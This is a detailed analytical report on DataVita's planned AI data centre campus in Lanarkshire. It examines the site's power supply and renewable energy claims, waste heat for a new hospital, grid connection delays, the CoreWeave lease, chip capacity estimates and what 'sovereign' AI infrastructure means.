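A data centre's batteries usually last only long enough for its standby generators to start. Data Center Map's *DataVita DV1* lists two complete sets of backup power equipment at DV1, each able to support the whole load, and at least one more cooling unit than the building needs. DataVita has not said how many generators DV4 would have. The generators would have to produce 10,800 MWh to keep a 150 MW site running for three days.

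Generators on that scale could affect air quality nearby. DataVita's air quality assessment covers extreme cases, including every standby generator at DV1, DV3 and DV4 running at once and an emergency lasting 72 hours, according to Project Scotland's *DataVita submits plans for new data centre at Chapelhall*. DataVita says that the Chapelhall campus has had no grid power cuts in more than ten years, and that DV1's generators have run unplanned for only one hour in that time.

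That record makes a long emergency look unlikely. But the one hour excludes routine tests, when the generators would normally run, and a larger campus will have more generators to test. Salivio (2026), in *DataVita seeks approval for third Chapelhall data centre*, reports that DV4's generators would have emissions controls and a permit from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. They would burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a renewable substitute for diesel with a lower carbon footprint, but burning it still produces some local air pollution.

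### Waste heat for the new hospital

In January, the partners agreed only to look into piping waste heat to the new Monklands hospital. By September, DataVita was "in discussions" with the hospital project and with BioCity, a neighbouring campus. None of them appears to have announced a contract, a price, a pipe route or a date for the first heat. Residents also suggested using the heat to warm a community greenhouse, and a feasibility study is under way.

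DataVita says that heat recovery is part of DV4's design "from day one". This is useful because adding the equipment later can mean shutting down part of a working cooling system. Scottish Enterprise advises developers at least to leave connection points on the cooling loop and space for a heat exchanger. Even with all of this in place, the building won't supply any heat unless someone pays for the pipes and agrees to buy the heat.

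The heat is also at a low temperature. Liquid-cooled computers typically produce water at 30 to 50°C, while modern heat networks usually supply it at 50 to 60°C and older ones at up to 100°C. A heat pump can make up the difference, but it needs electricity equal to about 20 to 35% of the heat it delivers. The designers of a new hospital can choose a heating system that works at lower temperatures, whereas converting an old building is expensive and disruptive.

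The new hospital's site is at Wester Moffat, on the edge of Airdrie and no more than a few kilometres from Chapelhall. Scottish Enterprise estimates that pipework costs £3,000 to £5,000 a metre, so a three-kilometre connection would cost £9 million to £15 million. It warns that connections longer than two or three kilometres may not be worthwhile unless they serve a lot of demand. A large hospital is one of the best customers for such a scheme because it needs heat all year.

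One hospital could use only a small part of the heat DV4 would produce. Scottish Enterprise estimates that data centres above 100 MW could supply enough heat for 49,000 to 69,000 homes, and suggests that centres of 5 to 20 MW would suit individual hospitals. Most of DV4's heat would go into the air unless the pipe to Monklands became part of a much larger network. The surplus would be largest in summer. Lanarkshire was a coal-mining area, and old mine workings could perhaps store some of this heat until winter, but the technique is not yet fully proven.

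The hospital would need another source of heat besides DataVita. Data centre operators usually offer heat only when they have it, because their first concern is to keep the computers running. They also tend to replace or refurbish their buildings after 15 to 25 years, while heat networks can last for 50. DV4, in turn, would need enough cooling of its own for times when the hospital took no heat.

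The two projects' dates fit reasonably well. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS Lanarkshire submits plans to rebuild Monklands Hospital* gives 2026 for the start of construction and 2031 for the opening, about two years after DV4 might begin operating. But the hospital's designers will have to choose a heating system well before it opens. NHS Lanarkshire wants the building to be net zero, and if it installs its own heat pumps, it will have much less reason to buy heat from DataVita.

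A similar project in Milton Keynes will use waste heat from data centres to warm a hospital and other buildings through a new heat network, according to BeBeez's *Data center waste heat will warm hospital in Milton Keynes, UK* (2025). Scotland has a small scheme at the University of Edinburgh, but Scottish Enterprise found no large data centre in the country supplying heat to others. It recommended that one organisation coordinate such projects, including in the growth zone, but did not name one.

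## Where the electricity will come from

The data centre that DataVita already runs at Chapelhall takes its electricity from the public grid. But in a January press release, the UK Government wrote that the growth zone's energy "will be drawn from on-site renewables". Some later accounts of this promise include the word "entirely", which is not in the press release. However, the release mentions no other source of electricity, so readers could easily have understood it that way.

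The release also describes the site as "in striking distance of land ripe for development" for wind and solar power. That suggests some generators would be built outside the site, so "on-site" was a loose description from the start.

DataVita called its planned system of more than 1 GW "grid positive", meaning it would export surplus electricity. In its announcement, carried by Scottish Financial News as *DataVita unveils £8.2bn green AI hub for Scotland*, the company also promised power at under 10p per kWh, with emissions below 5 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh. Peck writes in *DataVita’s North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone* that the renewables would produce more energy than the data centres used.

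By July, DataVita described the plan as 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar, Prolific North reports. These add up to 1,200 MW without batteries, whereas the January total included them. DataVita does not appear to have published the batteries' capacity.

### How private wires, batteries and the grid would work together

Electricity sent over a private wire does not cross the public network, so DataVita would avoid many of the charges on a normal bill. This helps explain the target of 10p per kWh. Even at that price, a site using a constant 500 MW would spend £438 million a year on electricity.

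The electricity supply has to match the data centres' demand at every moment. On a windy afternoon, the wind and solar farms could run the whole site and charge the batteries. Once the batteries were full, the surplus would go to the grid. When the wind dropped, the batteries would discharge until they were empty, and then the site would import electricity from the grid.

DataVita's plan always needed a grid connection, because the site could not export electricity without one. The connection would also have to be large, because on a still winter night the wind and solar farms would produce almost nothing, and a site using 500 MW would have to import nearly all of it. Private wires would cut the electricity DataVita bought over a year, but they would barely reduce the size of the connection unless the batteries could last through the calm or the data centres could use much less power during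 it.

Adam Eaton, chief executive of VIRTUS Data Centres, described a similar arrangement to MPs in July (Environmental Audit Committee, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, 2026). He said a private wire could feed a data centre directly while the grid dealt with the variability. VIRTUS, which says it is the UK's largest operator, buys 17% of its energy through a long-term contract, mostly for wind power. Eaton said most of its customers preferred a grid connection to on-site generation because the British grid is very stable.

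### The yearly balance

British onshore wind farms typically have a capacity factor of about 28%, and solar farms about 10%. In other words, a wind farm produces about 28% of what it would if it ran at full power all year. On those assumptions, DataVita's plan would produce:

- 800 MW of wind × 8,760 hours × 28% = 1.96 million MWh
- 400 MW of solar × 8,760 hours × 10% = 0.35 million MWh

The wind and solar farms would generate about 2.31 million MWh a year, equal to a steady 264 MW. This would cover 53% of the 4.38 million MWh a year needed to meet a constant demand of 500 MW. Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS) also found that the planned renewables would deliver only half the energy the site required.

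The result depends heavily on how much electricity the data centres use. The table compares the same wind and solar output with several levels of demand.

| Average demand | Electricity used in a year | Wind and solar output as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 575 MW (500 MW of computers, with a PUE of 1.15) | 5.04 million MWh | 46% |
| 500 MW | 4.38 million MWh | 53% |
| 375 MW (500 MW site at 75% load) | 3.29 million MWh | 70% |
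| 264 MW | 2.31 million MWh | 100% |
| 160 MW (published capacities of DV1 and DV4) | 1.40 million MWh | 165% |

The site would be "grid positive" over a year only if its average demand stayed below 264 MW. DataVita made the claim about a system serving 500 MW of data centres, which would exceed that limit at any realistic load. A smaller campus could meet the condition. The three Chapelhall buildings might use about 264 MW at the upper end of the estimate based on DV3's floor area.

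More productive wind farms would narrow the gap but not close it. Modern turbines on a good site might reach a capacity factor of 35%, which would raise the total to 2.80 million MWh a year, or 64% of what a constant 500 MW load would use. Meeting all of that demand would require a wind capacity factor of about 57%, twice the typical figure. DataVita could also build more wind and solar. With the same mix and typical capacity factors, it would need about 2,270 MW in total, nearly double the plan.

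If part of the 1,200 MW turned out to be batteries, the balance would be worse, because each 100 MW of wind that DataVita replaced with storage would cut generation by about 245,000 MWh a year.

### Hours without wind

A yearly balance counts surplus electricity from April towards the computers' use in January, when that surplus would not be available. The next table gives illustrative outputs for the same 1,200 MW in four different hours, with the data centres using 500 MW in each.

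| Conditions | Wind | Solar | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy, sunny summer day | 640 MW | 240 MW | 380 MW surplus |
| Windy winter night | 640 MW | 0 | 140 MW surplus |
| Average for the year | 224 MW | 40 MW | 236 MW shortfall |
| Calm winter night | 40 MW | 0 | 460 MW shortfall |

The surplus in windy hours counts towards the 53%, but much of it would go to the grid. Without very large batteries, the site would therefore get less than 53% of its electricity directly from its own wind and solar farms.

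Batteries can store electricity for use a few hours later. A proposed battery site near Wishaw would have 400 containers and a capacity of around 1 GW, according to *Battery storage unit plan takes a step forward* (Thomson, 2025). If it could run at full power for two hours, a common design for grid batteries, it would hold 2,000 MWh, enough to supply a 500 MW site for four hours. Supplying that site for a week would take 84,000 MWh, or 42 times as much. Batteries can cover an evening or smooth out a gusty day, but nobody builds them to last through a calm week at this scale.

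Arka Chanda, of the Centre for Economic Transition Expertise at the London School of Economics, told the Environmental Audit Committee that data centres use electricity at a fairly flat rate day and night. He said this makes it "quite difficult" to run them all year on wind, solar and batteries alone, especially because output varies between seasons. He made an exception for places with hydropower, which is not part of DataVita's plan.

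The data centres could also adjust their demand. Tone Langengen, of the Tony Blair Institute, told the same MPs that a data centre running constantly from the grid "does not really help" a system with so much variable wind. One with its own batteries or generation could stop drawing on the grid when supplies were short, and there are trials of moving computing work to other times. Training an AI model is easier to pause than a service people are using. But CoreWeave would earn nothing from idle chips, so it would need a good reason to switch off hundreds of megawatts for days.

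### How much land the plan needs

Prolific North compares the proposed wind farms with Whitelee, south of Glasgow, the UK's largest onshore wind farm. DataVita's 800 MW is about one and a half times Whitelee's capacity, and Whitelee covers roughly 55 square kilometres. At the same density, the new turbines would need about 82 square kilometres, or 20,000 acres, which is more than twice the 9,000 acres of the whole growth zone site.

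Solar farms need much less space than wind farms, usually 2.5 to 4 acres per MW. DataVita's 400 MW of solar would need about 1,000 to 1,600 acres, bringing the total for wind and solar to nearly 90 square kilometres. APRS estimates 100 square kilometres. Both estimates suggest that the plan would need more than twice the land in the zone, before counting any space for the data centres.

If DataVita covered all 9,000 acres with turbines at Whitelee's density, it could fit about 355 MW of wind capacity. Adding the full 400 MW of solar panels between the turbines would bring the yearly output to about 1.22 million MWh, or 28% of what a constant 500 MW load would use. This is probably the most that "on-site renewables" could supply if all the generators had to be inside the zone.

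Whitelee is an older wind farm, and new turbines are more powerful. Boralex's *Torrance Wind Farm Extension 2* describes a four-turbine, 26.4 MW project at Harthill, in the same council area. DataVita would need about 121 turbines of that size. But larger turbines have to stand further apart, because each one slows the wind for those behind it. Spread evenly over the 9,000 acres, 121 turbines would be about 550 metres apart. That is tight for turbines with rotors that are usually at least 150 metres across, and it leaves no room for the homes and roads in this fairly built-up part of Scotland.

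Turbines and their access tracks occupy only a small part of a wind farm, and farming can usually continue around them, so DataVita would not have to buy or build on all 82 square kilometres. It would still need agreements with many landowners, as well as private wires to wind farms well outside the zone.

### Wind, solar and battery projects nearby

Several energy projects have come forward around the site:

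- At South Langridge Farm, HFD's possible fourth data centre would come with battery storage, as STV News reported.
- On the Fernieshaw Estate, near Hareshaw, a company called EEB67 Limited applied for a solar farm with batteries, according to The Gazette's *Fernieshaw Solar Farm & Battery Energy Storage Facility* (2024).
- At Harthill, Boralex is developing its four-turbine extension.
- At Hartwood, near Shotts, ABO Wind received consent for a wind farm in January 2018.
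- Near Wishaw, the 1 GW battery project went to North Lanarkshire Council in June 2025, as Thomson reported.
- ILI Group has also applied to Scottish Ministers for consent for a project, and left copies of the application at Newarthill Library, according to a notice in The Gazette.

Only the South Langridge Farm proposal comes from DataVita's parent group, and its energy component would store electricity rather than generate it. The other developers could sell DataVita electricity, but none appears to have announced a deal, and the known projects are small compared with the planned demand. At a typical capacity factor, Boralex's four turbines would produce about 65,000 MWh a year, or 1.5% of what a constant 500 MW load would use.

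There may be other applications in the area, but none is known on the scale of a group of wind farms one and a half times the size of Whitelee. Applications on that scale would be easy to find, because any onshore wind farm above 50 MW in Scotland needs consent from Scottish Ministers, and the developer has to advertise its application.

Chanda told the Environmental Audit Committee that data centres take about 12 to 24 months to build and new generating capacity about three years. For 800 MW of wind to be running by January 2030, construction would have to start almost immediately. Consent does not guarantee a quick start. According to *Hartwood Wind Farm*, ABO Energy originally aimed to deliver that project in 2019, but it later wrote only that it hoped to make further progress "soon".

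DV1's expansion and DV3 will almost certainly run on grid electricity when they open. The bank loans announced in August are for those two buildings, and neither DataVita nor the government has announced separate finance for the wind and solar farms.

### The July 2026 investigation

The Guardian concluded from correspondence obtained through a freedom of information request that the developers had misrepresented their power plans. According to Prolific North's summary, the government and the developers privately acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision" while publicly promising up to 1 GW of new energy infrastructure. The documents suggested that the site had "virtually no chance" of powering itself from on-site renewables by 2030.

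Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'* quotes one of the letters, which Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, sent in February to Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director. Swinney wrote, "I recognise that power provision remains a key issue", and promised to work with the UK government and others "to secure timely grid connections" so that the development could go ahead quickly.

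That letter is good evidence that the grid connection was still unresolved weeks after the January announcement, and that DataVita knew it. The word "remains" suggests that the problem was not new. The letter is weaker evidence that anyone had given up on the wind and solar farms, because the quoted passage does not mention renewables, and a site with its own would still need the grid on calm days. The arithmetic and the lack of applications for large wind farms are stronger evidence against the plan.

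The word "bunk" in the headline comes from an unnamed engineering consultancy analyst who has advised several growth zone projects. Speaking about the programme in general, the analyst told the Guardian that the figures behind "many schemes" were "at best indicative, and at worst complete bunk". CMS repeated the main finding in an August briefing for clients, along with the Guardian's earlier report on doubtful investment figures for a data centre site in North Tyneside.

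The government replied that the Lanarkshire site would connect to the national grid. Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?* reports the government's position that renewables would still meet the site's energy needs "overwhelmingly". Morning Star quotes another reply, in which a spokesperson said Lanarkshire was set to be the first growth zone "to see hardware rolled out", but this does not address where the electricity will come from.

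DataVita told the Guardian that its energy strategy relied on "new renewable generation, private-wire infrastructure and intelligent connection to Scotland's electricity system". The published reply still includes private wires but gives no locations, dates or amounts of power. It also gives the grid more prominence than the January announcement, in which DataVita mentioned it mainly as somewhere to send surplus electricity.

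### What changed between January and August

The UK Government's wording shifted in the same direction. The table compares the passages on energy in its two press releases.

| | 29 January 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the electricity | "on-site renewables" | "Scotland's low-carbon energy mix" |
| Share from renewables | No share given | "overwhelmingly" |
| On-site generation | More than 500 MW planned within four years | Not mentioned |
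| Advantage of the location | Close to land suitable for wind and solar | "abundant energy supply" and position in the electricity network |

In January, the claim was about particular generators that DataVita would build, but by August it was about the electricity that everyone in Scotland uses. The August claim would apply to any factory or office on the Scottish grid, and it would remain true if DataVita never built a turbine.

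The August wording also treats "renewable" and "low-carbon" as synonyms. Scotland's low-carbon electricity includes nuclear power from Torness, which is not renewable.

The government did not announce a change of plan or withdraw the earlier statement. Quinn still said in the August release that DataVita delivers AI infrastructure "from the energy that powers it through to the applications". The private wires may still be built, but the government's description of how the site will run no longer depends on them.

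### The grid connection

DataVita has a working connection at Chapelhall, which supplies DV1. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published the size of any new connection for the growth zone, or when it would be ready.

Apatura has been much more open than DataVita about its electricity supply. Its proposed data centre nearby, at Ravenscraig, would use 550 MW of grid connections due by 2030, according to Scottish Financial Review's *£3.9bn giant green AI data centre plan for Ravenscraig* (2025). The connections could be late, but outsiders can check progress against that date. DataVita has given no comparable figure for its own site.

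Someone filed an information request asking NESO for any letters confirming connections for growth zone applicants, and the amount of power in each, but no letter for Lanarkshire appears to be public. Swinney wrote about "timely grid connections" in February, which suggests that DataVita had not yet secured 500 MW from the grid.

Prolific North says new developments usually wait eight to ten years for a grid connection, so a project that joined the queue in July 2026 would connect between 2034 and 2036. The government has said its help for growth zones could cut the wait by up to five years. A full five-year cut would move the connection to between 2029 and 2031. These dates are only a rough guide, because DataVita may have applied before July and the network company may be able to connect the site in stages. On these estimates, a full connection by 2030 would depend on the priority measures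 working almost perfectly.

Waiting for equipment could cause further delay. A large connection needs transformers, high-voltage cables and switchgear, which controls the current. Data Centre Magazine reports that the average wait for a transformer is 128 weeks, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and that some orders take more than four years. With an average wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029.

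Scotland's network companies are buying the same equipment for their own upgrades. SP Energy Networks, which runs the grid in central and southern Scotland, has a £12 billion programme that includes 12 major substations. Shilpika Gautam, who heads the energy infrastructure company Opna, told the magazine that manufacturers serve these bulk buyers first, while a single data centre project goes "to the back of a four-year book". DataVita could not avoid the shortage by using private wires, because wind farms and their cables need transformers and switchgear too.

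Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Eaton told the Environmental Audit Committee that the UK had approved this for only two data centres, although he thought temporary generation could be useful in the meantime. At the same hearing, the MP Barry Gardiner said that a gas-powered data centre approved in Bedfordshire would emit 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. DataVita does not appear to have proposed gas generation in Lanarkshire, and if it used gas, it could not claim to run the site almost entirely on renewables.

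### What buying renewable electricity achieves

A company can buy ordinary grid electricity and still describe it as renewable if it buys enough certificates to match its use over a year. The owner of a wind or solar farm can receive one certificate for every MWh the farm produces, so a site using a constant 500 MW would need 4.38 million certificates a year.

The certificates do not change the physical electricity supply. If DataVita bought them from an existing wind farm, the turbines would produce no more electricity than before, and someone else would lose the right to call it renewable. The data centre would still add 500 MW to demand, and on a calm night gas-fired power stations might have to provide most of it. At roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, a day at 500 MW on gas power would emit about 4,800 tonnes, with or without the certificates.

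A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a generator's output. A developer can use the promised income to borrow money for a new wind farm, and if the farm would not otherwise be built, the contract adds renewable electricity to the system. A contract with a wind farm that already has customers or a guaranteed price adds little. DataVita's private wires would reduce emissions most if they connected new wind and solar farms that had no other way to sell their power.

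Chanda told the Environmental Audit Committee that some renewable energy credits remain valid for up to 16 months, so a company can count summer solar power against the electricity it uses on a winter night. He recommended matching supply and demand hour by hour, and cited a recent paper in the *Electricity Journal* which found that this reduces emissions much more, largely because it gives companies a reason to invest in batteries. Under hourly matching, DataVita could not count electricity it exported in windy hours against electricity its data centres imported in calm ones.

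There is still a reasonable case for putting data centres in Scotland. Scottish wind farms received about £343 million in 2025 for reducing their output, according to a report by the energy data firm Montel, cited by Data Centre Magazine. When a data centre in Lanarkshire uses this surplus wind power, its extra emissions are close to zero. Langengen told the MPs that emissions from a data centre in the UK are 43% lower than from one in the United States and 31% lower than from one in Germany, so if companies are going to use the computing anyway, hosting it in Britain is better for the climate.

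Chanda was less optimistic. His centre estimates that data centres could account for up to 8% of the UK's emissions in 2035, partly because their demand would keep gas power stations running for longer. Langengen's comparison uses each country's electricity mix, whereas Chanda's estimate includes how large new demand changes that mix. Chanda's approach is more useful for a 500 MW site, particularly if the new wind farms start operating years after the computers do.

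### The "97% lower" claim

DataVita's most precise environmental claim, reported by Scottish Financial News, is that its electricity would emit less than 5 grams per kWh, "97% lower than the London grid average", which implies about 167 grams for London. At those rates, using a constant 500 MW would cause about 22,000 tonnes of emissions a year in Lanarkshire and 730,000 tonnes in London. Peck also says, more loosely, that the carbon intensity is 97% lower than at "other major UK data centre hubs".

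The 5-gram figure allows gas to supply at most 1.25% of the site's electricity, even if the rest has no emissions. That is equivalent to running the whole site on gas for about 110 hours a year. Making and installing wind turbines emits around 10 grams for each kWh they go on to produce, so DataVita must be leaving those emissions out.

Under the 800 MW and 400 MW plan, the grid would supply at least 47% of the electricity for a constant demand of 500 MW. To keep the overall average below 5 grams, grid electricity would have to average less than about 11 grams. That may be possible in Scotland when the wind is strong, but the site would draw most from the grid when the wind was weak and gas plants were more likely to be running.

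DataVita could still report a figure below 5 grams by buying certificates, or by using a yearly average for Scottish electricity. Its announcement does not explain the method. Without new wind and solar farms, either figure would mostly reflect electricity that Scotland was already producing.

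## Who will use the computing capacity

CoreWeave has leased DV1 and DV3 for 15 years, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026). The lease is not public, and neither CoreWeave nor DataVita appears to have published the number of megawatts, the rent, the start date or the terms for ending it early.

It is also unclear whether the lease covers all of DV1. The National Wealth Fund wrote that CoreWeave had contracted the "full capacity of both" buildings, but DataVita has served other customers from DV1 for years, and DV2 in Glasgow is too small to take all those customers. More likely, CoreWeave is taking DV1's expansion and all of DV3, and the existing customers are staying in DV1.

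### What CoreWeave rents and what it brings

In a lease of this kind, the tenant usually rents halls that already have power, cooling and physical security, then installs its own servers, chips and networking equipment and runs its own software. The law firm BCLP's guide, *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements*, describes the contract as part property lease and part technology service agreement. It advises making each side liable for losses from whatever it controls. Under this approach, if chips in DV3 overheated, liability would depend on whether DataVita's cooling or CoreWeave's equipment had failed.

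CoreWeave then rents out the computing power. The roles are divided similarly at a CoreWeave site in Chester, Virginia. According to *CoreWeave Chester VA* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centres, a company called Chirisa raised $200 million to fit out the building. CoreWeave leases the building and owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI uses the chips, but marks this as speculative.

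Nobody has named the final user of the Lanarkshire computing capacity. CoreWeave wrote in 2025 that its UK expansion would serve AI labs, businesses, public bodies, research institutions and start-ups, but did not say how much each group would get. A single AI lab, British or foreign, could rent all of the Scottish capacity. Training a model can take weeks, so it makes little difference how far the engineers are from the data centre.

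Some companies publish much more about their leases. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) describes another 15-year agreement, in which the AI cloud company Fluidstack is paying $7 billion for 245 MW of computing capacity, or about $1.9 million per MW each year. Fluidstack can renew for up to three five-year terms and has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more at the same campus. If CoreWeave has a similar right in Lanarkshire, it could get the first chance to lease DV4.

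### The rest of the 500 MW

No tenant appears to have been announced for DV4, for the possible data centre at South Langridge Farm or for anything beyond them. At the end of October, Alexander (2026) wrote in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* that CoreWeave was the only tenant announced in the zone.

CoreWeave's lease covers two buildings, which even on generous assumptions would have less than a third of the capacity reported by Computer Weekly. Its article *Scotland gets AI growth zone boost in Lanarkshire* said in its summary that CoreWeave was building a 500 MW AI cloud. Quinn's remark in August that every megawatt was contracted referred only to the project that the new loans would pay for.

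Dell Technologies is also coming to the zone, but as an office tenant. Its Scottish team will move to Mercury House, in what the UK Government calls the AI Innovation Park. The announcement does not mention Dell renting any data centre capacity.

### How many chips the buildings could hold

NVIDIA's own announcement confirmed that CoreWeave chose Grace Blackwell Ultra chips. Neither company said how many, but the number can be roughly estimated from the power supply. These chips come in racks of 72, and a full rack draws roughly 140 kW, or 1.9 kW per chip including its share of the rack's other electronics. Allowing a little more for storage and networking elsewhere in the hall gives 2 kW per chip, or 500 chips per MW.

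| Power for the computers | Chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|
| 16 MW (DV1's expansion alone) | 8,000 |
| 48 MW (low estimate for the lease) | 24,000 |
| 148 MW (high estimate for the lease) | 74,000 |
| 435 MW (if 500 MW is the whole site, with a PUE of 1.15) | 217,000 |
| 500 MW (if it is the computers alone) | 250,000 |

The two estimates for the lease use a rough range of 32 to 108 MW for DV3, based on its floor area. The low estimate adds only DV1's extra 16 MW, and the high estimate adds DV1's full 40 MW. Both treat DV1's published capacity as power for the computers, so they may be slightly too high.

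CoreWeave's budget points towards the lower end. Epoch AI estimates that the Chester site, with 82 MW for its computers, cost $3.1 billion. At the same cost per MW, the £1.5 billion CoreWeave has announced for this phase of its UK expansion would pay for a little over 50 MW. It would pay for more if CoreWeave spent it only on equipment, but some of it may go to sites outside Scotland.

Epoch AI's forecast for Chester is also consistent with the figure of 2 kW per chip. It expects the site to gain 31 MW by the second quarter of 2027, along with computing power equal to 38,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 0.8 kW per H100. A Grace Blackwell Ultra chip does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, which implies about 2 kW per chip.

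CoreWeave will probably not keep the same chips for the whole lease. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) notes that operators replace computing equipment more often than buildings or power systems. DataVita has allowed for this at DV1, where the new racks will handle up to 400 kW, nearly three times what a rack of the planned chips needs. Later chips may each use more power but do much more work, so the number of chips could fall even as computing power rises.

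### How this compares with other sites

Even the leased capacity is large by the standards of British public research. Isambard-AI, the national AI supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,400 Nvidia chips (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). DV1's expansion alone could hold about 8,000 chips of a newer generation.

The UK aims to have 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030, more than three times what it has now, according to Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*. The leased buildings would provide roughly 1% to 2.5% of that target, and a full 500 MW would provide about 8%.

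A 500 MW site would still be exceptionally large in Britain. Alexander compiled a dataset of 154 working data centres of all kinds and found that their computers could use about 2.1 GW in total. Only one, near Cardiff, was above 100 MW. The complete Lanarkshire site would equal almost a quarter of that total.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest American data centre sites, began operating in 2025 and has a design capacity of about 1.2 GW. The full Lanarkshire plan would be about two-fifths of that size. The part that CoreWeave has leased would be between 4% and 12% of Abilene's capacity, closer to the size of an ordinary CoreWeave site such as Chester.

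### What "sovereign" means

The National Wealth Fund, the Scottish National Investment Bank and DataVita have all used the word "sovereign" when discussing the project, but the term has no settled meaning. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK government has resisted pressure to define its ambitions for technology sovereignty, citing national security.

Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign Cloud in the UK* defines a sovereign cloud strictly, as one "entirely operated, located and governed within a country's borders". In evidence to MPs and peers in February 2026, quoted by the House of Lords Library, AI minister Narayan defined AI sovereignty more loosely, as having enough "strategic leverage" to ensure continued access to critical inputs. Under his definition, whether Britain can count on using the computers matters more than who runs them.

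| | Lanarkshire | Do published documents establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Chapelhall, Scotland | Yes |
| Owner of the building | DataVita, part of the Scottish company HFD Group | Yes |
| Owner of the chips | Probably CoreWeave | No, but this is its usual arrangement |
| Law that binds the operator | UK law, and US law because CoreWeave is American | Yes, though its practical effect is uncertain |
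| Priority for British users | None known | No |

CoreWeave has used chips as collateral for loans, as Clifford Chance notes, so a lender might have a claim on the chips CoreWeave owns in Lanarkshire if the company failed to repay.

### The case for calling it sovereign

The National Wealth Fund describes the project as its first support for computing capacity in the UK. Its chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, said the guarantee would help deliver "critical compute capacity for the UK's sovereign AI ambitions". Quinn said, "The UK needs its own AI capability, built here and run here." Ross Dobbie of the Scottish National Investment Bank spoke of expanding "the country's sovereign digital capability".

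A data centre in Scotland is subject to British courts and regulators, and CoreWeave cannot remove the building or its power connection. When CoreWeave's lease ends, DataVita can let the space to a British company. Without such buildings, British users would have to rely on computers abroad, whoever owned them.

Narayan's approach also leaves room for foreign companies. He told the committee that Britain needs first to secure enough of the critical inputs, particularly advanced chips, then to have a range of suppliers so that it can bargain, and "ultimately to build British". CoreWeave would add to the range of suppliers beyond Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have almost two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to the House of Lords Library. But CoreWeave is also American, so it does not reduce Britain's exposure to US government decisions.

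### The case against

Andy Hazell, who works with users of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, makes the strongest objection. "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch," he wrote. In June 2026, the US government banned foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from all customers worldwide, including British companies that had started building on them.

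The US government had lifted the restrictions by the start of July. They applied to AI models rather than data centres, so they would not have stopped the chips in Lanarkshire from running. But a British company using those models on CoreWeave's computers would still have lost access to the models. An order aimed at CoreWeave itself could also affect the equipment, because CoreWeave controls it.

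Experts disagree about how likely that is. Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, told the BBC he was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would cut off digital services to Europe or the UK. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group point to US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, after which one of its judges, Kimberly Prost, reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. The House of Lords Library sets out both views. The sanctions show that American companies will cut off individuals abroad when US law requires it, but cutting off a whole country would be a much bigger step.

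US law could also affect data privacy. CoreWeave is based in Livingston, New Jersey, according to FutureScot's *US hyperscaler to work with Scotland’s DataVita*. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the US government can require American companies to hand over data they host, even on computers in another country. In 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

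Ian Murray, a minister at DSIT, told MPs in March 2026 that the department had made no "central assessments" of what the CLOUD Act means for UK government data, though he pointed to the UK's data protection rules for transfers abroad. In Lanarkshire, the law would matter most if a hospital or council put confidential records on CoreWeave's computers, and less if an American lab used the computers to train a model, because US law already applies to that lab.

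A separate objection is that renting space to foreign companies does little to build up British ones. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, asks whether the growth zones and partnerships with American companies amount to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It recommends that such partnerships require joint development and the transfer of knowledge to Britain. Nobody has announced any such terms for the Lanarkshire lease.

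### Whether British users get priority

The objections would be somewhat weaker if British users had a guaranteed share of the computing capacity. Even a small share would be useful. Ten percent of the low estimate for the lease would be 2,400 chips, nearly half the number in Isambard-AI.

Neither the companies nor the government appears to have announced such a right. It could be in the lease or in the application for growth zone status, but the lease is unpublished and the Scottish Government has withheld the application. On the evidence available, British researchers and public bodies would have to compete with CoreWeave's other customers for the capacity and pay the market price.

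CoreWeave's use of the word "sovereign" is ambiguous. In 2025, after describing the Scottish site, it wrote that it was planning "an additional sovereign AI infrastructure deployment" with other Nvidia equipment. "Additional" might mean that the Scottish site was also sovereign, or only that this was another project. CoreWeave did not explain what would make either project sovereign.

The project does not meet the strict definition because an American company will operate the computers. It could meet Narayan's definition, but only if the unpublished terms give Britain some assurance of access.

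### DataVita's existing cloud service

DataVita already sells its own cloud service, which has a much stronger claim to sovereignty. The National Wealth Fund says DataVita's public-sector customers rely on the company to keep "critical national workloads on sovereign UK infrastructure". DataVita is a Scottish company and runs the service from buildings in Scotland, so the CLOUD Act does not give US authorities the same direct route to the data. DataVita may still depend on American chips and software.

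The lease gives CoreWeave all of the capacity in the new buildings, leaving none for these public customers, although the August announcements describe them alongside the lease. A Scottish council could remain a DataVita customer without using CoreWeave's chips. To offer its public customers large-scale AI computing from DV3, DataVita would have to rent capacity back from CoreWeave.

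## Where the £8.2 billion comes from

Neither DataVita nor the government appears to have published a breakdown of the £8.2 billion. In the announcement that Scottish Financial Review quotes, DataVita described a plan with three connected parts: data centres, renewable energy and Innovation Parks. It gave one total but did not say how much each part would cost, who would pay, or whether the total includes the chips, which cost far more than the buildings that hold them.

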